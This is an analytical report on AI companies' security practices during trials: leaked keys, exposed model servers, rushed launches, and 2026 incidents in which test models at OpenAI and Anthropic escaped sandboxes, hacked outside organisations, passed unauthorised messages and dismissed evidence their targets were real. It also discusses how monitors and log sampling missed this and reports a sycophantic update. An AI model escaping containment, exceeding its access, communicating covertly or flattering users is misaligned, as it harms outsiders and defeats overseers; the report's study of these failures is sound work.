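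In November 2025 Wiz published the results of a broader search, covering the 50 leading private AI companies on a Forbes magazine list. It looked for keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, including in old versions, deleted copies and employees' personal accounts. Wiz reported that 65 per cent of the companies had leaked at least one key that it could verify. Almost half of its warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply. This poor response may be more revealing than the leaks, because an address for security reports costs very little to set up.

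The 65 per cent is a share of companies, not projects. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, reported in 2025 that 4.6 per cent of all public projects on GitHub contained at least one leaked secret. If a company had 23 public projects, each with a 4.6 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 66 per cent. This calculation is rough, since leaks within a company aren't independent and Wiz counted only keys that it had verified. But it shows that a company could be among Wiz's 65 per cent without being more careless than the average programmer.

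GitGuardian also found that 6.4 per cent of projects whose developers used GitHub's AI coding assistant contained a leaked secret, compared with 4.6 per cent of public projects in general. The assistant may have caused some of the difference, but people who use it may also write more code, or more of the kind that needs keys.

It is hard to tell how many of the leaked keys came from trials. Programmers often put experiments and demonstrations on GitHub, and a key in a discarded experiment works until somebody cancels it. Wiz found keys in places that developers had probably forgotten about, which suggests that nobody cleaned up after the experiments ended.

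### Open model servers, agent tools and AI-built apps

Other scans cover AI systems that people run themselves. Ollama is a free program for running a model on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, so an open Ollama server usually means someone changed a setting, perhaps to reach the model from another machine. In September 2025 the network company Cisco reported finding more than 1,100 such servers with a search engine for internet-connected devices. About a fifth had a model ready for anyone to use.

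In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries. This was far more than Cisco found, mostly because Cisco searched briefly while SentinelOne and Censys counted every host they saw over 293 days. Many of those hosts appeared only occasionally, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the hosts offered models that could call tools, which makes an open server more dangerous than one that only produces text.

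Many of these servers run on home internet connections, so they probably belong to hobbyists rather than companies with products to launch. A hobbyist's server can still harm other people if a stranger uses it to write spam or fraud messages. But the total is very weak evidence of how AI companies treat their trials, and neither scan could distinguish business pilots from personal projects.

Scans of agent tools have a different weakness, which is that they find only servers reachable from the internet. AI agents often reach files, databases and other programs through servers that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 of these servers on the open internet and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. This doesn't mean that every such server lacks protection, because the scan missed those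 on private networks. A stranger who can read a list of tools also can't necessarily use them.

The scans most relevant to trials covered apps that people build by describing them to an AI tool. In the spring of 2025, an employee of the coding company Replit examined 1,645 apps made with Lovable, a competing product. In 170 of them, or about 10 per cent, anyone could read information about users, such as names and email addresses, because the database lacked rules on who could see which records. In October 2025, the security company Escape scanned 5,600 publicly available apps made with several such tools and reported more than 2,000 serious weaknesses, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data.

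Many of these apps were first versions that their makers had put online to see if anyone wanted them, so they were trials in practice, even without a "beta" label. Some already held real people's data. The makers may never have known that a protection was missing, as with the insecure first drafts in the password experiments. The scans are therefore good evidence that the apps were weak and exposed, but almost no evidence that their makers chose to put off security work.

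The people who ran these scans had something to gain from high numbers. Wiz, GitGuardian, SentinelOne, Censys, Knostic, Escape and Cisco all sell security products or services, and a competitor's employee ran the Lovable scan. Google, which agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz, competes with many of the AI companies that Wiz examined. Other researchers can repeat a scan more easily than an interview, which limits how far a vendor can exaggerate, but the vendor still chooses what to look for, what counts as serious and which figure to put in the headline.

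None of the app scans included a matching group of ordinary websites. If 10 per cent of small websites built by hand also left user data open, the Lovable result would show that beginners make mistakes with or without AI. Researchers could learn more about deferral by scanning the same products during a preview and again after general availability. A large fall in open databases would suggest that companies were leaving security until the end, while similar numbers would suggest that the weaknesses had little to do with the trial phase.

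## Case reports of product launches

A scan can show that a database is open to strangers, but it rarely shows that anyone chose to leave it open. For a few launches, journalists, regulators or the company have reconstructed who made the decision and why. The five launches below, by Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, took place between 2022 and 2026.

### Bing with GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, nominally as a release gate. Microsoft says the board reviews powerful models before their "first release or downstream deployment", and that GPT-4 went through this process.

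Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without telling them, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. This account comes from an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the board had not approved the test, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

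In 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the tests hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam. It is therefore fairly certain that the GPT-4 test took place. The claim that Microsoft bypassed the board rests more on people from OpenAI's side, and Microsoft could argue that a small test wasn't a "first release".

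The accounts also disagree about who knew of the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against it, but also that the company's leadership didn't hear of it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from staff below the leadership. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the company's directors about the test. One director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

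If the safety board reviewed GPT-4 only after the Indian test, Microsoft put off the review and exposed users to the model in the meantime. Microsoft may also have learned less from the test than it should have. In February 2023, a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which the new Bing called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently seen similar behaviour months earlier. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft went ahead, but at first only with a limited set of users.

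Altman reportedly wrote in a message that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need review by the same safety board, but the company's lead counsel disputed this. In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert on non-profit organisations testified that directors could not accept such conduct. But Musk's lawyer had asked the expert to assume that it had happened, so the testimony doesn't help to prove the allegation.

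### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 as the new model behind ChatGPT. It was the company's first big chance to use new tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed this work into a single week before a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

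OpenAI agreed that the testing took a week but disputed that the process had failed. A member of its testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

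Both sides say the tests lasted a week, so their length is well established. It is harder to judge whether a week was enough, partly because the testers had prepared. They had held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

They had also agreed on a fallback in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible, because a bad result could still change what the public received even though the launch date was fixed. The plan's weak point was that the advisers who had to interpret the results would have little time, as the testing team had warned them. That might be enough time to notice an obvious danger but not to argue about a doubtful one.

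OpenAI deprioritised the tests of GPT-4o rather than deferring them. It finished them before the launch, but the launch date came first and the tests had to fit into the time left. Employees expected the model to pass, and many were dismayed by how the company treated the process rather than by any danger they had found.

### From months to days

More people made similar complaints the following year. On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for o3. Sources blamed the need to keep up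 with Meta, Google and xAI.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. These articles all retell the same Financial Times report, so they are not independent evidence.

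Three weeks later, in a public explanation of a different launch, OpenAI wrote that it had "extensive evaluation and testing in place before launch" for the severe risks it knew about. Both this statement and the accounts of the newspaper's sources can be true, since a company can run many tests in a few days.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4, while the people testing o3 could reuse them. A computer can also run thousands of prepared questions overnight. But testers still have to look for dangers that nobody has written a question about, and this takes time.

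Suppose a team has an equal chance each day of finding a hidden danger and needs 60 days on average. It would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the danger in 180 days, but only an 8 per cent chance in five days. Ten teams working separately for five days would together have a 57 per cent chance. A company can therefore make up for some of the lost time by hiring more testers, but the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI had cut resources as well as time.

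### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o provides the best evidence of how a company weighed its tests before a launch, because OpenAI published its own account of the decision. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please people even when this did them no good, and it validated doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

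In an A/B test, companies normally choose at random who gets the new version. The two groups are then alike on average, so if they respond differently, the version is probably the cause. This makes an A/B test a very good way to find a new version's effects, but only on what the company measures. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These all record whether people liked the product, not whether it was good for them.

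A man might ask whether he should leave his job to sell something he has invented. The old version lists the risks, the new one calls his plan brilliant, and he gives the new one a thumbs-up. If he runs out of savings six months later, the test will be long over and he will have no reason to change his rating. The test would also miss any harm to his family, who were never part of it.

Even when harm appears quickly, it can be hard to see in an average. Suppose the new version raises the share of conversations that users approve of from 70 to 72 per cent, but doubles the number of seriously harmful ones from 5 to 10 in every 100,000. If every additional harmed user clicked thumbs-down, that would lower the approval rate by only 0.005 percentage points.

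Harm that rare is also hard to detect, even when a company looks for it. By the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 8,000 conversations in each group to reliably detect the rise in approval, but about 470,000 in each group to detect the doubling of harm, and somebody has to check those for harm. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the doubling would mean 25,000 more harmful conversations a week.

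Another problem with the April update was that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks both as an extra training signal and to evaluate the result. If training had taught the model to earn approval by flattering people, the flattery would look like an improvement in the A/B test. A check is much more useful when it measures something that training didn't directly reward.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers.

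Always putting the testers' judgement above the quantitative results would also be a poor rule. People who know a product well may dislike any change of tone, and a company that stopped whenever someone felt uneasy would block many good updates. OpenAI could have made better use of the testers' unease by delaying the launch for a few days to test for specific faults. Its guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. But it had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance hadn't yet become part of the launch process.

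OpenAI knew about the risk but began adding a launch test for it only after the failure, which is good evidence of deferral. However, the company seems to have underestimated the danger rather than knowingly accepted it. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

### Grok and pictures of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress them without their consent. Some of the people in the photographs were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (Bryant) reports that the tool at one point allowed users to create and share more than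 6,000 sexualised fakes an hour.

This feature was open to the public, so its exposure was that of a full launch, whatever xAI called it. The best account of its safeguards is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), which followed a five-month investigation and found that the image tool had launched "without proper safeguards or sufficient consideration of potential privacy harms". Pixel Envy's *No Privacy Impact Assessment Was Conducted of Grok Imagine Until After Launch* points out that the companies had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier version of Grok's image generator, but did not assess those of the new one, Grok Imagine, until after its launch.

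X at first put the responsibility on users and added technical limits later. At the start of January, it said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Privacy assessment of Grok Imagine | After launch |
| Warning that users would face consequences for illegal content | Start of January 2026 |
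| Image editing limited to paying users on X | By 9 January |
| Block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | 14 January |
| Block on generating such images in places where they are illegal | 14 January |
| Switch that lets people stop Grok from editing photos they upload | After January |
| Promise to look for harmful images before anyone complains | By June |

The American Bazaar (2026) reported the limit to paying users and the promise about monitoring. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) and DW covered the wider blocks. Charging for a tool may reduce the number of people who misuse it, but it does not prevent misuse by paying users.

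xAI announced its main block within about two weeks of X's first warning. The cost or difficulty of building it is therefore a poor explanation for its absence at launch. The speed has a less flattering side too, since the block didn't work very well. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* judged the January limits a partial success at best, and said that people could easily get around the later switch. Some of the freelancers in the password experiments produced similar repairs when a client asked them to add security afterwards.

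The companies rejected the Canadian findings and said they had already removed illegal content and restricted the tool. In June the regulator still considered the safeguards inadequate and recommended that X suspend the function until it had better ones, but the regulator cannot force X to do so (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026). Investigations elsewhere lasted longer. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, and Vergnolle wrote in December that the European Commission's investigation would be a critical test of EU law.

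The regulator's findings establish weakness and exposure. The earlier privacy assessment shows that the companies knew how to do one, which suggests that they chose to release the new tool before doing another. That could still have been an oversight, but it is harder to excuse than the same lapse by a developer who had never heard of the procedure.

### The case for learning in public

AI companies call their general defence of releasing products early "iterative deployment". They argue that no laboratory can predict everything that millions of people will do with a product, so a company has to release it, watch what happens and improve it. They also argue that society needs time to get used to AI and adapts more easily to a series of small changes than to one enormous one.

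In 2023, Altman defended the release of ChatGPT as a great public service, saying that OpenAI could have kept building in private for five more years, according to a profile in The Atlantic carried by Magzter as *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*. The Decoder made a similar argument about Bing's strange chatbot, suggesting that large AI models may benefit society only if companies develop them together with the public.

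*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) recommends more laboratory testing and says that companies should ideally withdraw products whose risks they can't thoroughly reduce. This would protect users from a great deal of harm, but companies might never discover the problems that appear only in ordinary use.

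The case for iterative deployment is most convincing when a company exposes few people at first, watches them closely and can undo the change. The five launches met these conditions very unevenly.

OpenAI began the April 2025 update with a small A/B test, then released it to all users over two days. If OpenAI had kept the update to 1 per cent of users for a week, there would have been 250 extra harmful conversations in the example above rather than 25,000. Microsoft limited its early test to one country and later opened the new Bing gradually. Grok's image editing seems to have had no comparable limited release.

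OpenAI's monitoring caught the problem fairly quickly. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Microsoft says its tests in India informed its later work, but if Fortune is right about the early complaints, Microsoft either missed them or failed to fix their cause. xAI promised to look for harmful images itself only after the scandal, so its early warnings came largely from the people the images had harmed.

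A company can usually withdraw a model, but it can't undo the effects the model has already had. OpenAI couldn't take back advice that people had already followed. Sexualised images are even harder to undo because anyone can copy them. In June 2026, five months after the new limits, an investigation found explicit AI-made content still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

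It also matters whether a company could have learned the lesson without a public release. OpenAI can fairly claim that it learned from its users how often they wanted personal advice. But it could have tested for sycophancy in the laboratory, as it later planned to do. xAI had even less to learn from its release. People had been making fake nude pictures with software for years, so xAI could have known beforehand that some users would try.

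The argument about society fails if people don't know a trial is taking place. Indian users reportedly didn't know they were talking to GPT-4, and OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In both cases, the public couldn't prepare for the new version or knowingly help to judge it.

Iterative deployment is also a weak defence of the short tests for GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025. Those tests covered dangers such as biological weapons, where learning from the first disaster would be too late. OpenAI itself says it relies on real-world use to reveal subtle problems such as changes in tone, but tests for known severe risks before launch.

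### How a launch becomes a case report

Journalists and regulators rarely investigate a launch that went well. This makes case reports a poor guide to how often companies hurry, and an even worse guide to whether hurrying causes failures. Suppose companies rush the tests for half of all launches and rushing has no effect on whether a launch fails. Anyone who investigated five failures picked at random would still have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one with rushed tests, and might well blame that failure on the rushing.

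To find out whether rushing matters, researchers would need to list launches before knowing the results and ask the same questions about each. Restraint also tends to go unnoticed, because a company that delays a product for a month has little reason to tell anyone, although OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra did become public. Companies may therefore be more careful than their worst launches suggest.

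Many of the sources had quarrelled with the company they described. The New Yorker drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Musk, whose lawyers made the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, owns xAI, another competitor. The expert witness on Musk's side estimated his own earnings from the case at between $300,000 and $375,000.

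A source with a grievance can still be right, and sometimes the reported events caused the grievance. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He may have been bitter because of what he had seen. But people who were satisfied with the launch had less reason to call a reporter, and confidentiality agreements may have discouraged current employees of any opinion from speaking.

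Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. OpenAI gained little by admitting that it had made the wrong call on sycophancy or that it had compressed its testing of GPT-4o. The Canadian regulator had no product to sell and could examine the companies' practices directly. The claim that Microsoft bypassed the safety board is weaker because it comes mostly from the other side of a strained partnership, and the Financial Times' account of o3 relies on anonymous sources.

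All five products had also reached people outside the company, or were about to. Failures during internal tests are much harder for journalists to find, and the public usually hears of them only if the company discloses them or the damage spreads outside it.

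## Incidents during internal testing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Both then published far more about their internal precautions than developers normally do, so outsiders can see which protections the tests lacked and the reasons the developers gave for leaving them out.

### What the companies left off

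OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first account, on 21 July, that its deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" in the evaluation that led to the incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model tries to exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

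According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the missing "deployment safeguards" included classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The models also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's coding product to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations.

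Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it uses on public versions, but kept their safety training, so they were not "helpful-only" models. An outside partner, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

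### What a measurement needs

Both companies defended testing without the safeguards as necessary to measure what the models could do. OpenAI uses the results to decide how much protection the public version needs, so underestimating a model's abilities could leave customers with too little protection. Anthropic wrote that the practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

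The defence works only for protections that would change the score, such as a filter that blocks hacking. A monitor that scans the logs and alerts an engineer would not change it unless a false alarm led someone to stop a legitimate attempt.

| Protection | Would it spoil the measurement? | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Yes | Reduced | Kept |
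| Classifiers that block hacking | Yes | Off | Off |
| Instructions on what is off limits | Probably not | Only generic instructions | No limits on where to look |
| Live monitoring of the models' reasoning or actions | No | Reasoning monitors not used | None |
| Isolation from the internet | No | In place, but the models got around it | Missing by mistake |

Measurement therefore excuses only the first two rows. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made this point about the logs when he said he didn't know why leading laboratories weren't analysing them, since this "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). OpenAI's models broke into his company, but he was asking for something OpenAI already did elsewhere.

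The computer scientist Cal Newport also blamed OpenAI, arguing in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that the models did what such a test is designed to make them do and that the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness". That criticism is fair for the monitoring but less fair for the isolation. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the models worked, and the models got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

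OpenAI later checked how much difference the missing protections would have made. When it gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software used in its products, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. The reasoning monitors in use by late August would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

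These results probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked at the time. OpenAI called the first two results preliminary, and it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the monitors available in early July might have done worse. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the product instructions would have lowered the models' scores on the permitted tasks. If so, it had a better reason to leave the instructions out.

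In a similar check, Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it had first disclosed, and that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

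### How rare failures escape notice

Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, after the tests ended. Sampling works for common faults, but these incidents were rare. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1 per cent of those runs would have only a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six, and a check of 10 per cent would have a 47 per cent chance.

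Anthropic could easily do a full search of its records. It began one on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found three incidents, although the earliest dated from April. The search was hurried and missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in those records. A later scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

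Evidence of a break-in had been in Anthropic's own files for about seven months. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either, so nobody outside the company was likely to report it. Anthropic has plenty of computing power and models that can read logs, so the most likely reason it didn't look sooner is that nobody thought these tests needed checking.

### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

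OpenAI had warnings while its tests were still running. In late May, an internal team saw a model communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also covers this decision.

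On 5 July, staff discovered after another alert that models had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July.

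Better monitoring would have solved only part of this problem. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert, people to investigate it and a correct explanation of where the activity came from, but the test continued. The leaders who handled the July alert didn't understand the significance of the models' messages to each other, which another team had seen in May. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

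Outsiders know little about the reasons for the decision of 27 June and have only OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### The staff emails

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails, seen by its reporters, in which two employees had told top executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the part of the article that Business Standard (2026) carried under the same headline, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added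 no security protocols afterwards.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its AI development, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. In that summary, he doesn't dispute the emails or the executives' answer.

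Reporters saw written warnings from before the failure, which are more direct evidence of a choice than the recollections of pressure in most of the interviews described earlier. The evidence that nothing changed is weaker because it comes from two anonymous employees, who may not have known about every measure the company took.

It is also unclear whether the emails were about the tests that went wrong. The executives reportedly wanted to keep releases on time, but OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July activity, so the employees may have had other models in mind. Even so, if OpenAI had responded by monitoring all tests of its newest models, the monitoring would have covered this model too.

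Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The report also quotes Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, as writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations.

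Those complaints were mostly about who inside the company could read its code and research, so they are little evidence of how it supervised its tests. But they make it less likely that the two emails were an isolated misunderstanding. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also say it punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers, which the company denies.

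### A danger that METR had described

In January 2025, METR warned that models can harm outsiders before release and that an AI agent could go wrong even during training. It compared powerful AI to dangerous pathogens, which require strong security measures during research, long before anyone uses the results. It recommended that companies monitor models internally and avoid developing models that their precautions can't handle.

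The 2026 incidents support the warning but complicate METR's advice to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, because at OpenAI and Anthropic the tests themselves caused the harm. A company that runs its hacking tests three months earlier must also have the isolation and monitoring that make them safe in place by then, or it will run the same risk sooner.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made a related criticism at a briefing on 29 September 2026. He said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not put internal safeguards in place. He called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" without naming one (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan seems to have been drawing on what the companies had already disclosed, so his remarks are an informed interpretation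 rather than new evidence. He had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the companies.

### Measurement, neglect or misjudgement

The protections in these incidents were weaker than on the public versions, and the weaknesses exposed people outside the companies who weren't users. That answers two of the three questions from the background section. The third, whether anyone chose to weaken the protections, has a different answer for different protections.

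OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to switch off their classifiers, and they had a sound reason. Taken alone, this isn't deferral.

OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests looks much more like neglect. The company was already using its reasoning monitors on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on tests in which models with weakened refusals were trying to hack systems. In its August accounts, OpenAI gave no reason related to measurement for leaving these tests unmonitored. It may have started where it used agents most and planned to reach the evaluations later. That order would make sense if every use were equally dangerous, but these tests were among the most dangerous things OpenAI did with its models.

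Together with the emails, this is the best public evidence that a leading laboratory put off security work during a trial phase. It does not include a record of anyone deciding to leave these particular tests until later, so "deprioritisation" is the safer description.

In Anthropic's case, by contrast, nobody chose to leave the internet connection open. Each company apparently misunderstood what the other had set up, but somebody should have checked. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the test environment's configuration.

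In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and gave it priority over other work, including some research. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic was therefore not putting off security work in general, but it says that this effort "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

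Honest misjudgement explains some of what happened at both companies. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and it is hard to blame a company for failing to fix a vulnerability nobody knew about. Anthropic thought a test containing only fictional targets might appear low-risk. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. In September, it withdrew that description after finding that the models had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real.

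The UK AI Security Institute also misjudged a test. On 4 August, it reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its hacking safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. The institute has no product to launch, so commercial pressure can't fully explain such incidents.

Misjudgement is still a limited excuse. A company runs these tests because it doesn't know what a model can do, so its isolation has to be safe even if the model scores higher than expected. By 5 July, OpenAI also knew that its models could take over an internal service. Its decision to resume testing two days later, with the service repaired but still without using its reasoning monitors on the tests, is the hardest to defend in these accounts.

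### What changed afterwards

The companies acted quickly once they knew what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Blocked ExploitGym and sharply reduced its test environment's outside connections |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all its hacking evaluations |
| 23 to 25 July | OpenAI | Shut down work on the research model's family, locked away its weights and stopped training it |
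| 28 July | OpenAI | Chief executive said the incident had forced a pause in model training |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Announced compulsory reasoning monitors for training and tests in which its most capable models use tools |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Added a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
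| 9 September | Anthropic | Announced new pre-release tests and an independent investigation by METR |

Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported the pause in training, and its *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the announcement of 18 August. Nordqvist's *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's assessment. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

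On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI's most useful change may be its new rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false.

To address several smaller weaknesses, Anthropic requires outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to tell the model what it may not do, rather than what it supposedly can't. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because models that can't solve a task tend to look for other ways to complete it. At OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed in their unauthorised messages were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. Removing every unsolved task would go too far, though, because some may be solvable but very hard, and a test of maximum ability needs hard tasks.

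OpenAI added these controls in a hurry and wrote in July that they came "at the cost of research velocity". Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. If the executives had rejected more monitoring to save time, these delays used up some of the time they saved.

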